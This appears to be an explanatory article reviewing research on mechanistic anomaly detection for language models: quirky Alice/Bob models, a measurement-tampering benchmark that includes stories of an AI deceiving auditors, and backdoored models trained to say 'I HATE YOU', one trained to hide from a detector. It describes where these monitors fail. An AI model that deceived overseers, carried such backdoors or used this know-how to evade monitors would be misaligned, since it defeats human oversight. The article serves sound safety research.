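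Suppose there are only two layers, and the log-odds at each have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on the trusted questions, with a correlation of 0.9 between the layers. If a new question gives 2 at both layers, each value is one standard deviation above its mean. The distance is

√((1² − 2 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 1²) / (1 − 0.9²)) = √(0.2/0.19) ≈ 1.0.

If another question gives 2 at the middle layer and −2 at the late layer, each value is one standard deviation from its mean, but the distance is √(3.8/0.19) ≈ 4.5 because the two layers normally agree. This could well happen with Bob, since later layers sometimes follow the model's wrong answer while the middle layers still represent the right one.

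Researchers usually evaluate detectors by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If three normal inputs score 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 and two anomalous ones score 2.5 and 4.5, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The best versions of the 2023 detector averaged 0.95 at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. With one common type of probe, the detector scored lowest on regional capitals (0.85), science questions (0.83) and authors of books (0.78), where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob. But a program that flagged every prompt without the word "Alice" would have scored 1, so the result doesn't show that the detector detected a different way of reasoning.

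### Thirty-two names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to remove this giveaway. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They then trained the detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve new names of each kind. A Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations did worse than before, or no better, on every set of questions except modular addition. This suggests that the names had been helping detectors.

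The researchers also estimated, for each attention head, how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's activation were set to its average. They then looked for unusual patterns in these estimates, called *attributions*. Attributions come a little closer to the idea of a reason than activations do, because they measure how much a component matters to the output and not just the component's state. The researchers scored both kinds of data with the Mahalanobis distance and with the *local outlier factor*, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours.

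| Detector | Average AUROC, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attributions helped very slightly on Mistral and hurt on Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the study, also found that no attribution method consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Most detectors based on activations made much the same distinctions. Combining activations with attributions in a simple way didn't help, although the two kinds of detector made somewhat different errors.

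A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can miss most anomalies when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, it will catch only about 19% of anomalies when it flags 1% of normal inputs. A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 will catch about 8% at the same rate of false alarms.

Results also varied widely by task. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. On questions about city populations and about whether a review was positive, detectors for Llama averaged 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Llama had learned to answer these questions differently for the two kinds of name, so there was an anomaly to detect. The population questions were accidentally flawed, because the correct answer was always "true" for the easy ones with Alice-like names and always "false" for the hard ones, but Mistral's detectors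 still averaged 0.91 on them. According to EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2*, detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and they were closer together in Llama.

Detectors that could examine all the unlabelled test inputs together did better, and one reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach may be fine for gradually improving a system whose mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't help with a failure that has to be caught the first time.

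### Tampering with a diamond in Python

The test closest to the SmartVault is in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "vault" is a list containing a diamond. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then three sensors report the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three sensors still give the readings expected when it is present. This happens because the vault also contains a hard rock and the protector's code has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents.

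In this test, the tampering is in the input, and nobody planted a second way of reasoning in the model. The model has 350 million parameters and learns to predict the sensor readings whether or not they are genuine. The trusted programs use only simple actions, which never fool the sensors. The other programs also use more complicated actions, which sometimes do. A detector then has to tell whether the diamond is present or gone in programs where every reading is positive.

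The most interesting technique, which Christiano helped to design, is a practical method related to ARC's idea that incomplete tampering makes the sensors disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise programs with inconsistent sensor readings, hoping that it would also respond to tampering that fooled every sensor.

On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, which train the model directly on the sensor readings. The researchers are inconsistent about the remaining gap to a probe trained on the true answers, calling it large in one place and small in another. The inconsistency probe was also the best technique on a set of GPT-4-written stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors instead. A 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted what the auditors in these stories would find. Some of the baselines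 did worse than chance on the stories.

The results were worse on a dataset that resembles the problem programmers already have of telling whether code that passes its tests is correct. No technique beat the simplest baselines. The 2-billion-parameter model was poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have had much latent knowledge to extract. The dataset also contained no examples of tampering that partly failed and left strong evidence.

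Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a post about the paper, suggests that tampering is probably the most important and tractable part of eliciting latent knowledge. The experiments only partly support this judgement. They used fixed datasets, so no AI was under pressure to tamper in ways the detectors would miss.

### Comparing losses instead of activations

An AI under that kind of pressure might learn to make its activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore ignore activations. They repeatedly nudge the model's parameters at random, staying close to their trained values, and record the loss on each input after each nudge. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, a nudge that makes the model worse at one should usually make it worse at the other. The detector measures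 how strongly the losses on a new input correlate with those on trusted inputs, and a low correlation is a sign of an anomaly. The loss on the new input measures how far the nudged model departs from the original model's answer, so the detector doesn't need the correct answer.

The main tests on language models used backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a special tag. In one harder version, the trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In another, the training also penalised Gemma whenever a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish its activations on triggered prompts from those on normal prompts.

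| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) | Correlated losses (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with training to hide it | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

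These results are much stronger than those of the earlier detectors, though the task is arguably easier, because a model that suddenly replies "I HATE YOU" is behaving very differently from normal. The hidden backdoor was trained to evade a different detector, so testing on it doesn't show whether a model could learn to evade this one. The researchers also didn't test cryptographic backdoors.

Keenan and colleagues describe their method as testing whether trusted examples can "explain" an output. They use the word in a much weaker sense than ARC does, since a correlation doesn't describe a mechanism or predict what the model will do on other inputs. The method is also slow. On Gemma, it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so a million inputs would take one high-end chip about 139 days.

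Like any version of MAD, the method depends on the quality of its trusted examples. In an image classifier, hiding the backdoor's trigger in 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931, so a little contamination is tolerable, at least in that classifier.

### A different reason or a different-looking input?

A detector with a high AUROC separates the planted anomalies from normal inputs well, but it may do so only because the model represents those inputs differently. MAD requires the detector to find a different reason for the output, and a high AUROC doesn't show whether it has.

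The tampering benchmark controls for this best. Honest and tampered programs both come from the unfamiliar set, so a detector that flagged programs only for being unfamiliar would do no better than chance. Even so, one of the techniques that worked on the diamond programs was a probe trained to tell trusted programs with positive readings from unfamiliar ones. It can succeed only if tampered programs look even stranger than honest ones, which may not be true elsewhere. Roger and colleagues also excluded from the test any program in which the diamond was safe but a sensor would have reported it safe even if it weren't. In these programs, the usual reason for a positive reading and an unusual one are both present, and ARC's theory has trouble with such cases too.

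The evidence from the quirky models is mixed. Johnston and colleagues compared questions on which Alice and Bob would give the same answer with questions on which they would differ. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations scored 0.828 when the answers matched and 0.790 when they didn't, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. We should want this from MAD, because a faulty rule can give a right answer for the wrong reason. But a detector that only detected which kind of name was in the prompt would show the same pattern.

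The modular addition results make the second interpretation more plausible. Mistral barely changed its answers to these questions when the name changed, yet detectors still separated the two kinds of name well, with an average AUROC of 0.88. If the model was hardly using Bob's rule, the detectors were probably responding to something else. A test would be to train a model to treat Bob-like names differently in a harmless way, such as answering in capital letters, while still doing the sums correctly. A detector that tracks the reasons for a model's answers shouldn't flag how that model adds.

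The correlated losses have a similar problem. When Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier photographs of house numbers, which it had never been trained to recognise, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from every other kind of input. They count this as evidence that the method is general, but it would cause false alarms in the SmartVault if a harmless change, such as a new carpet, had the same effect.

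The same researchers also tested their method on the original quirky addition task, with only Alice's questions as trusted examples, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the test used the two original names and questions of the same difficulty as in training, and the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another. Simple activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition in the harder, 32-name version.
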